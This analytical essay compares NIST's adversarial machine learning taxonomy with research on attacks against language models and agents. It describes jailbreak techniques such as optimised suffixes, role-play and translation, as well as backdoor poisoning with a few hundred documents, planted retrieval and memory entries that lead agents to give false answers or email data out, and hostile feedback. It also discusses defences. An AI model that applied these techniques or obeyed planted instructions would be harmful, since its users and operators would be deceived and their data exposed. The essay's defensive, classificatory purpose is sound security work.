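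By 2025, Vassilev and colleagues had changed the list of what attackers try to do to a model from "disrupt, evade, compromise, or abuse" to "disrupt, evade, compromise, or misuse". The new goal, misuse enablement, is narrower than abuse. They define it as deliberately getting round technical restrictions that the owner has placed on a system's use, such as those meant to stop it from producing output that could harm others. They moved fraud and manipulation by outsiders to the integrity category, which removed much of the old overlap.

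Neither the slides nor the report explains the choice of the word "misuse". The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, had already used it in draft guidelines on misuse risk released in July 2024. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced a second draft, and Maia Hamin, a member of the institute, co-wrote the 2025 report. That report's list of keywords still includes "abuse".

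### Who is harmed?

In the spam cases, the attacker is an outsider and the victim is the person who relies on the filter. Indirect prompt injection usually follows the same pattern, and Vassilev and colleagues note that it often harms the model's primary user. With misuse, the attacker may be a paying customer who receives the output they wanted, and the victim may be someone who has never used the system, such as the recipient of a phishing email.

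Some direct prompting attacks do not follow this second pattern. A user who extracts a system prompt harms the company that wrote it, and one who manipulates an agent into running database commands may harm the company that operates it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore place direct prompting under the older goals as well.

Vassilev and colleagues treat misuse by a customer as a security problem because a model's safeguards can be attacked, even though the service stays available and need not leak any secrets. Developers now use system prompts and further training to restrict what a model will do. These restrictions differ between models, but the techniques for getting round them are often the same, whether the user wants malware or propaganda. Researchers can therefore classify the techniques without first agreeing on which uses are harmful.

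This argument makes the category workable, but it also makes what counts as an attack depend on the owner's choices. SEI argued in 2020 that a model is secure or insecure only relative to a policy, and misuse enablement comes closer to that view than NIST's other goals do. NIST's definition covers only technical restrictions, so a customer who breaks the terms of service without bypassing a safeguard has not carried out an attack. Neither has a criminal who uses a model built without safeguards, although SC Media's discussion of abuse mentioned FraudGPT and WormGPT, two models advertised to hackers.

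A jailbreak could also count as an integrity violation, because the model gives the attacker the desired output instead of refusing as its owner intended. The separate misuse goal is still useful because the defences differ. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that companies log activity, verify customers' identities and ban people who appear malicious, which makes sense if the user is the attacker. In the email case, banning the user would punish the victim and not the person who sent the email.

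### Is a jailbreak a form of evasion?

Some jailbreaks descend directly from evasion attacks on classifiers. To make a classifier give input *x* a chosen wrong label, an attacker can look for a small change δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;-\log P(\text{chosen label}\mid x+\delta)$$

To jailbreak a language model, an attacker can look for a suffix *z* to add to a forbidden request *x*:

$$\min_{z}\;-\log P(\text{agreeing opening}\mid x\circ z)$$

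The attacker targets only the opening of the reply because the model writes one token at a time, each depending on those before it. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a reply which begins by agreeing often continues that way.

The search is harder for text than for images, because an attacker can't change a word slightly the way they can slightly brighten a pixel. One solution, HotFlip, represents edits to a text as a string of zeros and ones and uses the gradient to choose among them. It was designed to fool classifiers, such as those that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and later researchers adapted it to generative models.

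Jailbreak suffixes share other features with evasion attacks. Some work with many requests, much as a universal perturbation works on many photographs. Some also transfer from models with public parameters to models available only through queries.

Jailbreaks differ from evasion attacks mainly in what counts as success. An evasion attack succeeds when the model gives the wrong label, but a chatbot's reply has no correct label. One way to handle this is to treat the model as a filter that should refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. A jailbreak is then a false negative, and it fits the Berkeley class of exploratory integrity attacks. However, this covers only the decision to refuse, and a model may agree to a request and then write something useless.

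Researchers therefore need a separate test of whether a reply is harmful. In automated red teaming, one model writes prompts, a second answers them and a third judges the answers. Vassilev and colleagues reported in 2024 that this method can produce a jailbreak in only dozens of queries. But the number of successes it reports depends on the judge's accuracy, and the judge may label harmless replies as harmful or miss harmful ones.

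Many jailbreaks also involve no optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues divide these manual methods into two groups:

- **Competing objectives** set one thing the model learned in training against another. For example, a user may ask it to play a character who never refuses, so that following the user's instructions conflicts with the safety training.
- **Mismatched generalization** uses inputs that the model can understand but that its safety training did not cover. Users may put a request in code, translate it into a less common language, replace words with synonyms or split sensitive words into pieces.

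The second group looks much like spammers' tricks from 2003, which also included synonyms and split words. Both work because attackers send a kind of text that the system wasn't trained on. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result suggesting the problem will persist. If a model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it, so training that only makes the behaviour rarer leaves the model open to attack.

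Some systems also have a separate classifier that checks requests or replies for harmful content. An attacker who gets a harmful request past this classifier has carried out an evasion attack in the ordinary sense, because the classifier mislabeled the request. If the chatbot then answers, the attacker has used the same prompt to evade the classifier and misuse the chatbot.

NIST is inconsistent about whether evasion applies to generative AI. The 2024 edition lists evasion among the attacks that also apply to generative AI, but the 2025 edition omits it from the corresponding list. The 2025 glossary, however, broadened "adversarial example" to include inputs that cause "misbehavior" as well as misclassification, which would cover a request with an optimised suffix. NIST's March 2025 announcement also still listed "evasion, poisoning, privacy, and misuse" as the types of attack on generative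 AI. The most defensible reading is that "evasion" describes how some jailbreaks work, while a jailbreak is defined by getting round a restriction.

### How many poisoned documents does a large model need?

Developers train language models on text from so many websites that they cannot check it all. An attacker can buy an expired domain that a published dataset still links to and replace the content there. SC Media reported one research group's estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a major dataset this way would cost $60. Later in training, developers also collect examples and ratings from many people, and an attacker could be among them.

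Until recently, researchers usually described the attacker's power as a share of the data. Vassilev and colleagues reported in 2024 that an attacker could cause targeted failures by poisoning 0.001% of a dataset collected from the web. Alina Oprea, a co-author, instead used an absolute number in NIST's announcement of that edition, saying that an attacker might need to control only "a few dozen training samples".

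The difference matters as models grow. If every document is 1,000 tokens long, 0.001% of a dataset of 6 billion tokens is 60 documents, and 0.001% of one with 260 billion tokens is 2,600. Larger datasets therefore offer some protection if an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents, because the attacker has to place more of them, but no protection if it depends on the number.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a direct test on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scaled the data to each model's size, following a common estimate of how much text makes the best use of a given amount of computing power. In every case, 250 poisoned documents compromised the model to a similar degree, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times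 as much clean data as the smallest. Smaller experiments varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and how the poisoned documents were spread through training. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

If each document had 1,000 tokens, 250 documents would make up about 0.004% of the smallest dataset and 0.0001% of the largest. To remove them from the largest, a developer would have to find roughly one document in a million.

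These results are consistent with Kearns and Li's theorem, in which the attacker needs a certain share of the data. Their attacker wants to raise the error rate over all inputs, so the false examples have to outweigh genuine ones. A backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that rarely occurs in ordinary text, additional clean documents almost never contain it, so they do little to counter what the model learns from the poisoned ones. This may explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant, and it suggests that the finding would not extend to attacks meant to make a model worse in general.

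The evidence is also limited to models of up to 13 billion parameters. Vassilev lists Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 400 billion, about 30 times as many. The number of documents needed might rise at that scale, although the experiment's results show no sign of this.

The experiment exposes a gap in the taxonomy's definition of training data control. Vassilev and colleagues define this capability as control over "a subset of the training data" without specifying its size. A threat model for a language model should state how many documents the attacker can place, as well as what share of the data they make up. It should also state the stage of training, because 250 documents may be easier to notice in fine-tuning, which usually uses far less data.

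Poisoning can also prepare a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues describe a backdoor that an attacker plants through the human ratings used in later training. Anyone who includes a certain word or phrase in a prompt can then get the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The 2025 index does not list this combination of technique (backdoor poisoning) and goal (misuse enablement).

### Misuse in the index and in the diagram

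The 2025 edition lists attack classes in its index and also draws them in a diagram, but the two do not agree about misuse:

| Attack class | Under misuse in the index? | Under misuse in the diagram? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking and other direct prompting | Yes, as "Prompt Injection" (.018) | Yes |
| Indirect prompt injection (.015) | No | Yes |
| Data poisoning (.013) | No | Yes |
| Backdoor poisoning (.023) | No | Yes |
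| Fine-tuning circumvention | No | Yes |

The text matches the diagram on backdoors and the index on indirect prompt injection. For indirect prompt injection, it lists only availability, integrity and privacy, though the words "at least" leave room for others. The index also uses the label "Prompt Injection" for a class that the text calls direct prompting, even though the glossary treats prompt injection as a separate, narrower term.

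Other entries have similar problems. The text discusses data poisoning of generative models as a supply-chain attack, but the index lists only model poisoning under that heading. The text gives separate identifiers to availability attacks through indirect injection (.016) and to time-consuming background tasks (.017), but the index has neither.

Vassilev hoped companies would use the index to build products that check whether systems comply with the standard. A product that relied on the index alone would test for jailbreaks but not for fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, because that attack appears in the glossary and the diagram but has no identifier.

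## Does the division between training and deployment hold for retrieval systems and agents?

The division between training and deployment works well for attacks that change a model's parameters, but poorly for systems that save text and look it up later. An attacker who gets text into such a store can change future answers without changing the parameters. Under the 2010 and 2025 definitions, such an attack usually happens after training, but its effects can last as long as those of an attack on training data.

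### A document planted in a retrieval store

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents related to a user's question and adds them to the model's input. A company can then update the system's answers by adding documents instead of retraining the model. A separate model, the retriever, turns the question *Q* and each stored text *T<sub>i</sub>* into lists of numbers and scores how similar they are:

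$$s_i=\operatorname{Sim}(f_Q(Q),f_T(T_i))$$

Here *f<sub>Q</sub>* and *f<sub>T</sub>* are the retriever's encoders for questions and texts. The few highest-scoring texts go to the language model along with the question.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) attacked such systems by planting false texts. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. The retriever must select the planted text for that question, and the language model must give the wrong answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues wrote each text in two parts, one to meet each requirement. In the black-box version, the attacker cannot read the store or query either model.

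When five texts per question were planted in a store of about 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia, Google's PaLM 2 model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 questions. On two other collections, the figures were 99% and 91%. Each planted text combined a part designed for retrieval with a part that made the false claim. On the Wikipedia questions, the attack succeeded 3% of the time with only the retrieval part and 69% of the time with only the false claim.

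Five texts are about 0.0002% of that store, but the retriever passed only five texts to the model, and on average 4.8 of them were planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that *PoisonedRAG* works only when the retrieved texts include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. The attacker's share of the whole store therefore matters much less than their share of the retrieved texts.

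The attack in *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) needs only one planted document. The document contains instructions for the model, and the retriever selects it when a question includes a trigger, such as the name of a company or celebrity. Alina Oprea co-wrote both *Phantom* and the NIST reports.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested four language models with three triggers for each goal. When the goal was a hostile opinion about the person or product named, the attack succeeded on 80% to 96% of questions, compared with none when the document was absent. When the goal was to make the model refuse to answer, success ranged from 67% to 100%. However, the models had already refused 7% to 57% of those questions without any attack, and in one case the rate rose only from 57% to 67%. One model sent the retrieved text to an outside email address in 64% of trials, although the user had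 not asked it to send anything. They also demonstrated the attack on ChatRTX, an Nvidia product that answers questions about files on a user's computer.

Both attacks are exploratory under the 2010 definition because neither affects training. They are unusual because the attacker plants a document and an innocent user later sends the question. *PoisonedRAG* is targeted, while *Phantom* affects any question that contains the trigger, so it falls between targeted and indiscriminate. The 2010 division between integrity and availability does not apply, because a false statement about OpenAI is neither a false positive nor a false negative.

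In the 2025 scheme, Vassilev and colleagues list both attacks as "knowledge base poisoning", a form of indirect prompt injection that violates integrity. The attacker needs resource control, and the attack takes place at deployment. Their glossary limits poisoning to the training stage, so the name conflicts with the classification. Chaudhari and colleagues also use "backdoor poisoning" loosely, for an attack that works "without tampering with the training process".

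The term "prompt injection" fits *Phantom* better than *PoisonedRAG*, whose texts contain false statements rather than instructions. *PoisonedRAG* treats prompt injection as a competing method and reports that it succeeded on 62% of the Wikipedia questions.

### A false entry in an agent's memory

An agent is software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on its output with tools and returns the results to it. Many agents also have long-term memory, which consists of notes that the software saves in one session and retrieves in later ones. The benchmark *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the retrieval step as

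$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$$

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the user's request in session *t*, *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the memory left by the previous session, ρ is the retrieval method and *c<sub>t</sub>* is what it returns. If the agent reads a hostile web page in session 3, a note based on that page can enter *M*<sub>3</sub> and affect session 4 or any session after it.

Suppose an attacker posts a hotel review with a sentence implying that the user always books through the attacker's website. An agent reads the review and saves this as one of the user's preferences. Two weeks later the user asks for a flight, and the agent books it through that site. By then the attacker may have deleted the review.

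*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides a memory poisoning attack into three stages, in which the agent must save the false information, retrieve it for a later request and then act on it. Memory software often summarises or rewrites what it saves, so the saved text may not repeat the attacker's words, and a search for the original wording could miss it.

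*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured these stages with documents, web pages and code repositories designed to make assistants save invented facts about their users. GPT-5.5 saved them up to 99.8% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. When an assistant later retrieved a false entry, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

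Neither range is the success rate of the whole attack, because the second counts only cases in which retrieval succeeded. If an assistant saved 95% of false entries, retrieved half of them when they mattered and acted on 70% of those, the attack would succeed about 33% of the time. Those last two percentages are invented. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 50% for memory attacks on two agents. Attacks succeeded more often when an agent wrote to and read from its memory more readily, but that readiness also makes memory useful.

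Under the 2010 definitions, this attack is exploratory if "training data" means only the data used to fit the model, and causative if it includes the agent's notes. The 2025 report has no class for it. Indirect prompt injection describes the first session, when the agent reads a page that the attacker controls, but in later sessions the harmful text comes from the agent's own memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* explains that agents retrieve such entries without verifying their origin.

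The attack also resembles a backdoor. *MemPoison* (2026) contrasts a jailbreak, which affects only the current response, with a memory entry that stays dormant until a request contains its trigger.

### Feedback that enters training

Chatbot developers collect users' votes on their models' answers and periodically use the votes for further training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hostile user with no special access, who can write prompts and vote but cannot write the model's answers. The user therefore writes prompts that lead the model to produce a false statement some of the time, and votes for that statement whenever it appears.

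Their main experiment trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, of which 200 were hostile. The model chose a false description of an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker wrote the prompts. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would probably not have noticed the attack.

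The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, false claims about the invented animal had no effect on these answers, even when 40% of the examples were hostile. With 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to encourage, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after training on the original 200 hostile examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can more easily strengthen something a model already does than replace what it knows.

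They call the results of a second training method, DPO, "comparable", but report only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. They also did not test a commercial system, which might filter its feedback.

As with poisoned documents in pretraining, the number of hostile examples seemed to matter more than their share. In a test with false financial news, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time with 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, up from 34% before the attack.

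This attack is causative under the 2010 scheme, and Barreno and colleagues had allowed for a classifier that alternates between use and retraining on accumulated data. Under the 2025 scheme it is data poisoning, but the attacker's abilities do not match any item on NIST's list. Unlike an attacker under the label limit, this one chooses the label as well as the prompt. The model writes the rest of the example, so ordinary query access gives the attacker partial control of the training data.

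### Two ways to classify stored text

| | Planted document | False memory | Hostile feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What persists | A text in the store | A note in the agent's memory | A change in the model |
| Who is affected | Anyone whose question retrieves the text | Usually one user, or everyone who shares the memory | Potentially everyone who uses the updated model |
| Do any weights change? | No | No | Yes |
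| 2010 class | Exploratory, if storing text is not training | Exploratory, if storing text is not training | Causative |
| 2025 class | Indirect prompt injection | None; indirect prompt injection is closest | Data poisoning |

On one reading, the first two cases are deployment attacks because the model is untouched. This reading has practical advantages. An operator who finds a planted document can delete it, and later answers will no longer draw on it. Hostile feedback is harder to undo, because the developer may have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. Different companies also often handle the two stages. Vassilev and colleagues point out that one organisation may train a model and another build an application with it. The second company can then infer from the label "deployment" that the problem is probably in its own system.

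The other reading treats them as causative because past inputs shape later behaviour. Barreno and colleagues define a learning procedure broadly enough to include any method of choosing a classifier from data, and some of these methods involve no weights. A nearest-neighbour spam filter, for example, stores its training messages and classifies a new message by a majority vote of the labels on the most similar stored ones. Adding a mislabelled message to that store is an attack on training data. A RAG system works in much the same way, and in *PoisonedRAG* the planted texts need to outnumber the correct ones, which resembles the majority vote. NIST's glossary also describes RAG as a way to modify a model's "internal knowledge" without retraining.

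In the causative game, *f* would then stand for the model and its store together. The attacker's first move is to change the store, and the effect appears when a user asks a question.

The second reading needs a limit. If any text that affects a later answer counts as training data, so does the first message in a conversation, and almost every attack on a chatbot becomes causative. One possible limit is to call an attack causative only if its effect outlasts the session in which the attacker's text arrived. This would include a false memory and exclude a web page that an agent reads once and does not store. It works less well for a malicious email that stays in the inbox, because an assistant may read the email once or retrieve it in every search. It is more reliable to keep NIST's stages and record separately what persists, how long it persists and which users it affects.

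### The defences each reading suggests

If a planted document is a deployment attack, the natural defence is to treat retrieved text as untrusted and apply the usual measures against prompt injection. Limits on tools reduce the damage from any kind of planted text, but a filter for commands would miss *PoisonedRAG*'s false statements. Zou and colleagues tested two other defences, rewording the text and flagging text to which a language model assigns low probability, and judged both insufficient. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* reports that existing defences against prompt injection give incomplete protection against memory attacks.

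If the attack is causative, the defender should control what enters the store. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest strict access control, integrity checks and records of each document's source. They acknowledge that reliable records would need cryptographic signatures and an authority to issue the keys, and that excluding documents makes the system less useful. If an agent's memory recorded the source of each note, the owner could at least delete every note that came from a hostile page.

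Another possible defense, based on the Berkeley group's RONI, is to test how each new document changes the system's answers before accepting it. This would probably have the same weakness that RONI showed against focused attacks on SpamBayes. A *Phantom* document affects only questions that contain its trigger, so a test that left out the trigger would not detect it.

Barreno and colleagues also discuss robust statistics, the study of methods whose results change little when a small amount of the data is bad. A method's breakdown point is how much contamination lets an attacker manipulate the result at will. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a similar defence for RAG, in which the model answers separately from each retrieved document and the software combines the answers. If the software retrieves five documents and takes a majority vote, an attacker needs to control three of them. A single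 *Phantom* document would be outvoted if the other four gave the same answer, but *PoisonedRAG* averaged 4.8 planted texts, which would be enough to win the vote. The defence also requires more computation and probably makes answers worse, since the model cannot combine facts from several documents.

For feedback, both readings lead to the same place. Hillel and colleagues recommend that developers audit votes before using them for training.

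### Agents in the 2025 report

Vassilev and colleagues devote two paragraphs to the security of agents and give attacks on them no separate classes or identifiers. They explain how agents work, including the memory and planning abilities they may have, and warn that agents can be vulnerable to many of the attacks already described, including direct and indirect prompt injection. Because agents can use tools, an attacker who hijacks one may be able to run code or steal data. They say research on agents is still in its early stages. Elsewhere they name AgentDojo, a test of whether hostile data returned by tools can hijack an agent.

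This leaves several situations hard to classify, including chains of tools. Suppose an agent reads an invoice, copies the account number into a spreadsheet and later pays the bill from the spreadsheet. If the number on the invoice is false, the agent pays the wrong account at the third step, even though each step looks normal. The 2025 scheme can record that the attacker controlled the invoice and violated integrity. It has no field for the path from the invoice to the payment, which a defender needs to know to decide where to put a check.

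Systems with several agents blur the line between direct and indirect attacks. If one agent reads a hostile page and passes a summary containing the attacker's instructions to a second agent, the summary looks like a direct prompt, because the first agent acts as the primary user, whose instructions the second normally follows. But the first agent is also a victim, and the attacker is still a third party. NIST's definitions fit the system as a whole better than they fit each agent in it.

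An agent acts with permissions delegated by its user, so an outsider who cannot open a company's payroll file may be able to plant instructions for an agent that can. The attacker capabilities in NIST's taxonomy cover how the attacker reaches the model, but not what the model's owner has allowed it to do. A hostile email could therefore receive the same classification whether the agent can only draft replies or can also transfer money.

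### Newer taxonomies of attacks on agents

Several taxonomies from 2026 address these gaps, and they differ in what they do with the attacker's goals:

| Taxonomy | Main division | Attacker's goals |
|---|---|---|
| *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, March | Goals, with separate dimensions for routes and paths of attack | Kept and extended to seven |
| Chu, April | Seven layers of the system | Replaced by components as the main division |
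| *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, September | Affected part, trust boundary, violated security property and architecture | Partly kept, as violated security properties |
| *Agents of Chaos*, November | Eight causal mechanisms | Recorded separately |

*The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) stays closest to NIST. The attacker goals it lists include leaking data and subverting integrity, and it counts jailbreaks under integrity instead of giving misuse a separate class. It adds privilege escalation, persistence and supply-chain compromise, which it calls "enablers" because attackers use them to reach other goals. A false memory that makes an agent leak files would count as both persistence and a data leak, which describes the attack better than either "training" or "deployment" does.

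The same survey draws on two lists that security teams use. One, a list of software risks from the non-profit OWASP, includes "unbounded consumption", which is close to NIST's availability attacks. The other, MITRE's ATLAS, arranges techniques by the steps of an attack and includes prompts that copy themselves.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects that older taxonomies do not show which component is vulnerable or over what timescale a threat appears. Chu's replacement has seven layers, including memory, tool execution and coordination between agents. Chu crossed these with four further divisions to make 28 cells, then sorted 116 papers into them. Seven cells contained no defences, and three of those contained documented attacks. Like the nearly empty class in the Berkeley table, these gaps are only a hint, and they depend on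 which papers the survey included.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) adds trust boundaries, the points where information passes between parts of a system that trust each other to different degrees. For the two agents above, the classification could mark the message between them as the boundary the attack crossed. An attack may have several labels in each dimension, but the scheme omits the order of events by design, so it could not show that the false account number entered before the payment. The scheme also separates threats that researchers have only described from those they have demonstrated on a working agent.

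*Agents of Chaos* (2026) instead assigns each single attack to exactly one class, according to the mechanism that decides whether the attack works. It treats goals, carriers and affected components as separate dimensions. One of its eight classes combines memory poisoning with RAG poisoning, the two cases that fit NIST's stages worst, and separates both from ordinary prompt injection. Another class covers backdoors and other attacks that depend on a trigger. *Phantom* fits both descriptions because it needs a document in the store and a trigger in the question, and two people could reasonably disagree about which of those requirements is decisive.

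## Who uses the NIST categories, and do they match attacks on deployed systems?

NIST has started to fill the gap in its treatment of agents. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft successor to the 2025 report, and a NIST bulletin published that day said the draft focuses on attacks on agents (NIST, 2026). The draft has one index for attacks in general and a new one for attacks on agents. It uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies now use for AI in general. The taxonomy still covers the stage of an attack and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December, which gives readers less than six weeks, compared with nearly seven months for the 2023 draft.

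### A voluntary report with irregular updates

AI 100-2 is voluntary. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues state that it creates no legal requirement and no legal defence. Although Vassilev called it "a new standard" in slides from March 2024, the report's stated purpose is only to inform other standards and future practice guides. NIST repeated that purpose almost word for word when it announced the 2026 draft.

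Updates have come more slowly than planned. In slides, Vassilev promised annual updates, with a new draft in mid-2024 followed by a finished 2024 edition. The next edition came out in March 2025, more than 14 months after the first. NIST again planned to update the report every year, but the 2026 draft came out 19 months later and is not yet final. NIST also put off correcting the error in its 2025 index until a future update or revision.

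Citations of the report are easy to find, but they do not show that anyone uses its classes to sort attacks. In May 2026, for example, a national contact point added the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues to an OECD policy catalogue. The entry makes the report easier to find, but does not show that another government has adopted its terms. Cisco promoted the same edition on its blog, but two of the report's authors worked there.

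Gu and colleagues came closer to adopting NIST's taxonomy by organising their survey of latency attacks around it. A purchasing rule, testing product or incident database that required NIST's identifiers would be stronger evidence of adoption.

US security agencies published a detailed account of attacks on American AI companies in September 2026. They mapped the behaviour to MITRE's ATLAS, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

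### One campaign in three lists

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) sorts attacks on AI by tactic, meaning the intruder's goal at each step, such as gaining access to a model, and lists techniques for each. OWASP's 2025 list for applications built on language models instead ranks ten risks. Prompt injection is first, and "unbounded consumption", meaning excessive use of a model, is tenth.

The September accusation shows how these lists differ from NIST's. In a joint advisory (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

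MiniMax's alleged campaign makes a good test because it involved more than one kind of attack. The agencies describe the first step for the six companies as a group and the rest for MiniMax in particular:

1. The companies get round regional blocks by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations". They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers.
2. MiniMax sends prompts to several versions of Claude and Gemini and collects the answers. These include chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers.
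3. MiniMax uses this material to improve its own M2 model.
4. MiniMax also uses prompt injections to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that it is a MiniMax product.

The agencies do not explain the purpose of the fourth step. MiniMax may have wanted to keep references to Claude out of its training data.

| Step | NIST, 2025 | ATLAS | OWASP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting accounts through resellers | No attack class | Resource development, then AI model access | No separate entry |
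| Collecting answers | A capability, query access | Exfiltration | Unbounded consumption |
| Training M2 on the answers | Model extraction (.031), if it counts at all | "Extract AI Model" | Unbounded consumption, which covers copying a model |
| Convincing Claude Code that it belongs to MiniMax | Direct prompting attack | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |

NIST has no attack class for the first step, buying an account through a reseller, because it does not exploit the way a model learns. But this step may be the easiest to detect. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price. ATLAS is therefore more useful to a security team that wants to interrupt a campaign, because it includes the preparations.

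NIST's scheme is better for comparing attacks that have the same goal but use different methods. For instance, it puts both model extraction and prompt extraction under "privacy compromise". The two attacks call for different defences. A company can limit the harm from prompt extraction by keeping secrets out of its system prompt, but model extraction uses the chatbot's answers, which the company has to show to its customers.

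OWASP's ranking is meant for people who build applications on top of models, so it is less suited to companies that develop the models themselves. Excessive use may harm a small company that runs a shopping assistant mainly by leaving it with a large bill, while a company that spent heavily to develop the underlying model may be more concerned about losing its advantage to a competitor than about anything else on the list.

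The three lists would also produce different statistics. MiniMax's campaign could count as one privacy compromise in a table of goals, four or more entries in a table of techniques, and two in a table of application risks. One kind of attack might therefore appear more common than another only because of how the compilers divided up each campaign.

### Is training on a model's answers model extraction?

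In common usage, a distillation attack is a model extraction attack. Lawfare treats the two terms as names for the same thing. Distillation also closely fits the ATLAS entry for "Extract AI Model", as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, in which the attacker repeatedly queries a private model, collects its outputs, and uses them as labels to train a separate model that mimics the original.

NIST's definition is narrower. Vassilev and colleagues describe the aim of model extraction as learning about a model's architecture and parameters by sending it queries. An attacker can distil a model without learning either. The new model's parameters *w* come from solving

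$$\min_{w}\;-\sum_i\sum_t\log P_w(y_{i,t}\mid x_i\circ y_{i,<t})$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is a prompt, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the original model's answer to it, and *y<sub>i,t</sub>* is the *t*-th token of that answer. As before, ∘ joins texts end to end. The solution makes the new model likely to write what the original wrote. The original's parameters do not appear in the formula, and the two models can differ completely in size and design.

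Suppose a spam filter checks for two words and computes the score 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + 1.5*x*<sub>2</sub> − 1, where each *x* is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. It labels a message as spam if the score is positive. The score is −1 with neither word, 1 with only the first, 0.5 with only the second, and 2.5 with both. A competitor who sees only the labels can train a filter with the rule "spam if at least one of the words is present". This filter always assigns the same labels as the original, but the competitor has not learned the weights 2 and 1.5.

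Vassilev and colleagues' definition of model extraction, however, also includes making a copy that performs about as well as the original. By that definition, the competitor has extracted the filter, and a company that used distillation to reproduce the whole of one closed language model would also have carried out model extraction.

The alleged campaigns fit this standard less well. The NSA, CISA and FBI list 12 models from four American developers as sources for DeepSeek alone. They say DeepSeek sought particular skills, such as legal work, question answering and creative writing. A model trained on selected answers from 12 others is not a functional copy of any of them. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI had already published, so Moonshot could have downloaded them instead of extracting them.

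Distillation attacks also use the same computation as ordinary engineering, in which developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The agencies themselves call distillation "legitimate and useful" as a research technique. They object to how the companies got access and what they took, including breaches of American companies' terms of use. Whether a case counts as an attack therefore depends on what the model's owner permitted, much as SEI argued in 2020 that security depends on a policy.

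Other NIST categories cover parts of the conduct. If a developer withholds a model's chain of thought and a customer obtains it, that is a privacy compromise because restricted information has leaked. Bypassing a regional block might count as misuse enablement, since the block is a technical restriction on use, although NIST's examples mostly concern harmful outputs. Using a permitted account to train a competing model breaks the contract but bypasses no technical restriction, so it fits neither category unless the model's answers count as proprietary information.

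Distillation therefore counts as model extraction only on the looser reading, and only when the aim is to reproduce a particular closed model. The 2025 edition also leaves unclear whether model extraction applies to chatbots. The text includes it among the attacks that carry over to generative AI, but the index lists it only under predictive AI. An incident record would be clearer if it used "distillation" for the technique and noted separately whether the owner had allowed it and whether anything confidential had leaked.

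The classification affects the choice of defences. A company can make its model's parameters harder to solve for by returning less detailed outputs, such as labels without probabilities. This does little against distillation, because competitors train on the same text that paying customers need. The agencies instead recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues suggested a similar measure, giving false feedback to attackers who probe a filter. Both measures harm innocent users who are mistaken for attackers, and a customer who receives subtly worse answers may never find out.

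### What is known about attacks in practice

In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before chatbots and agents were widely used.

A later survey by the World Economic Forum, cited by Cisco, found that 37% of organisations had processes to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, and that 66% expected AI to affect cybersecurity more than anything else in the coming year. Kumar and colleagues, whose figure was 3 in 28, had asked about tools for protecting machine learning systems. The later question covered any process for checking AI tools, which might be as simple as a questionnaire for suppliers, so the two figures don't show a rise. Neither measures how often attacks occur.

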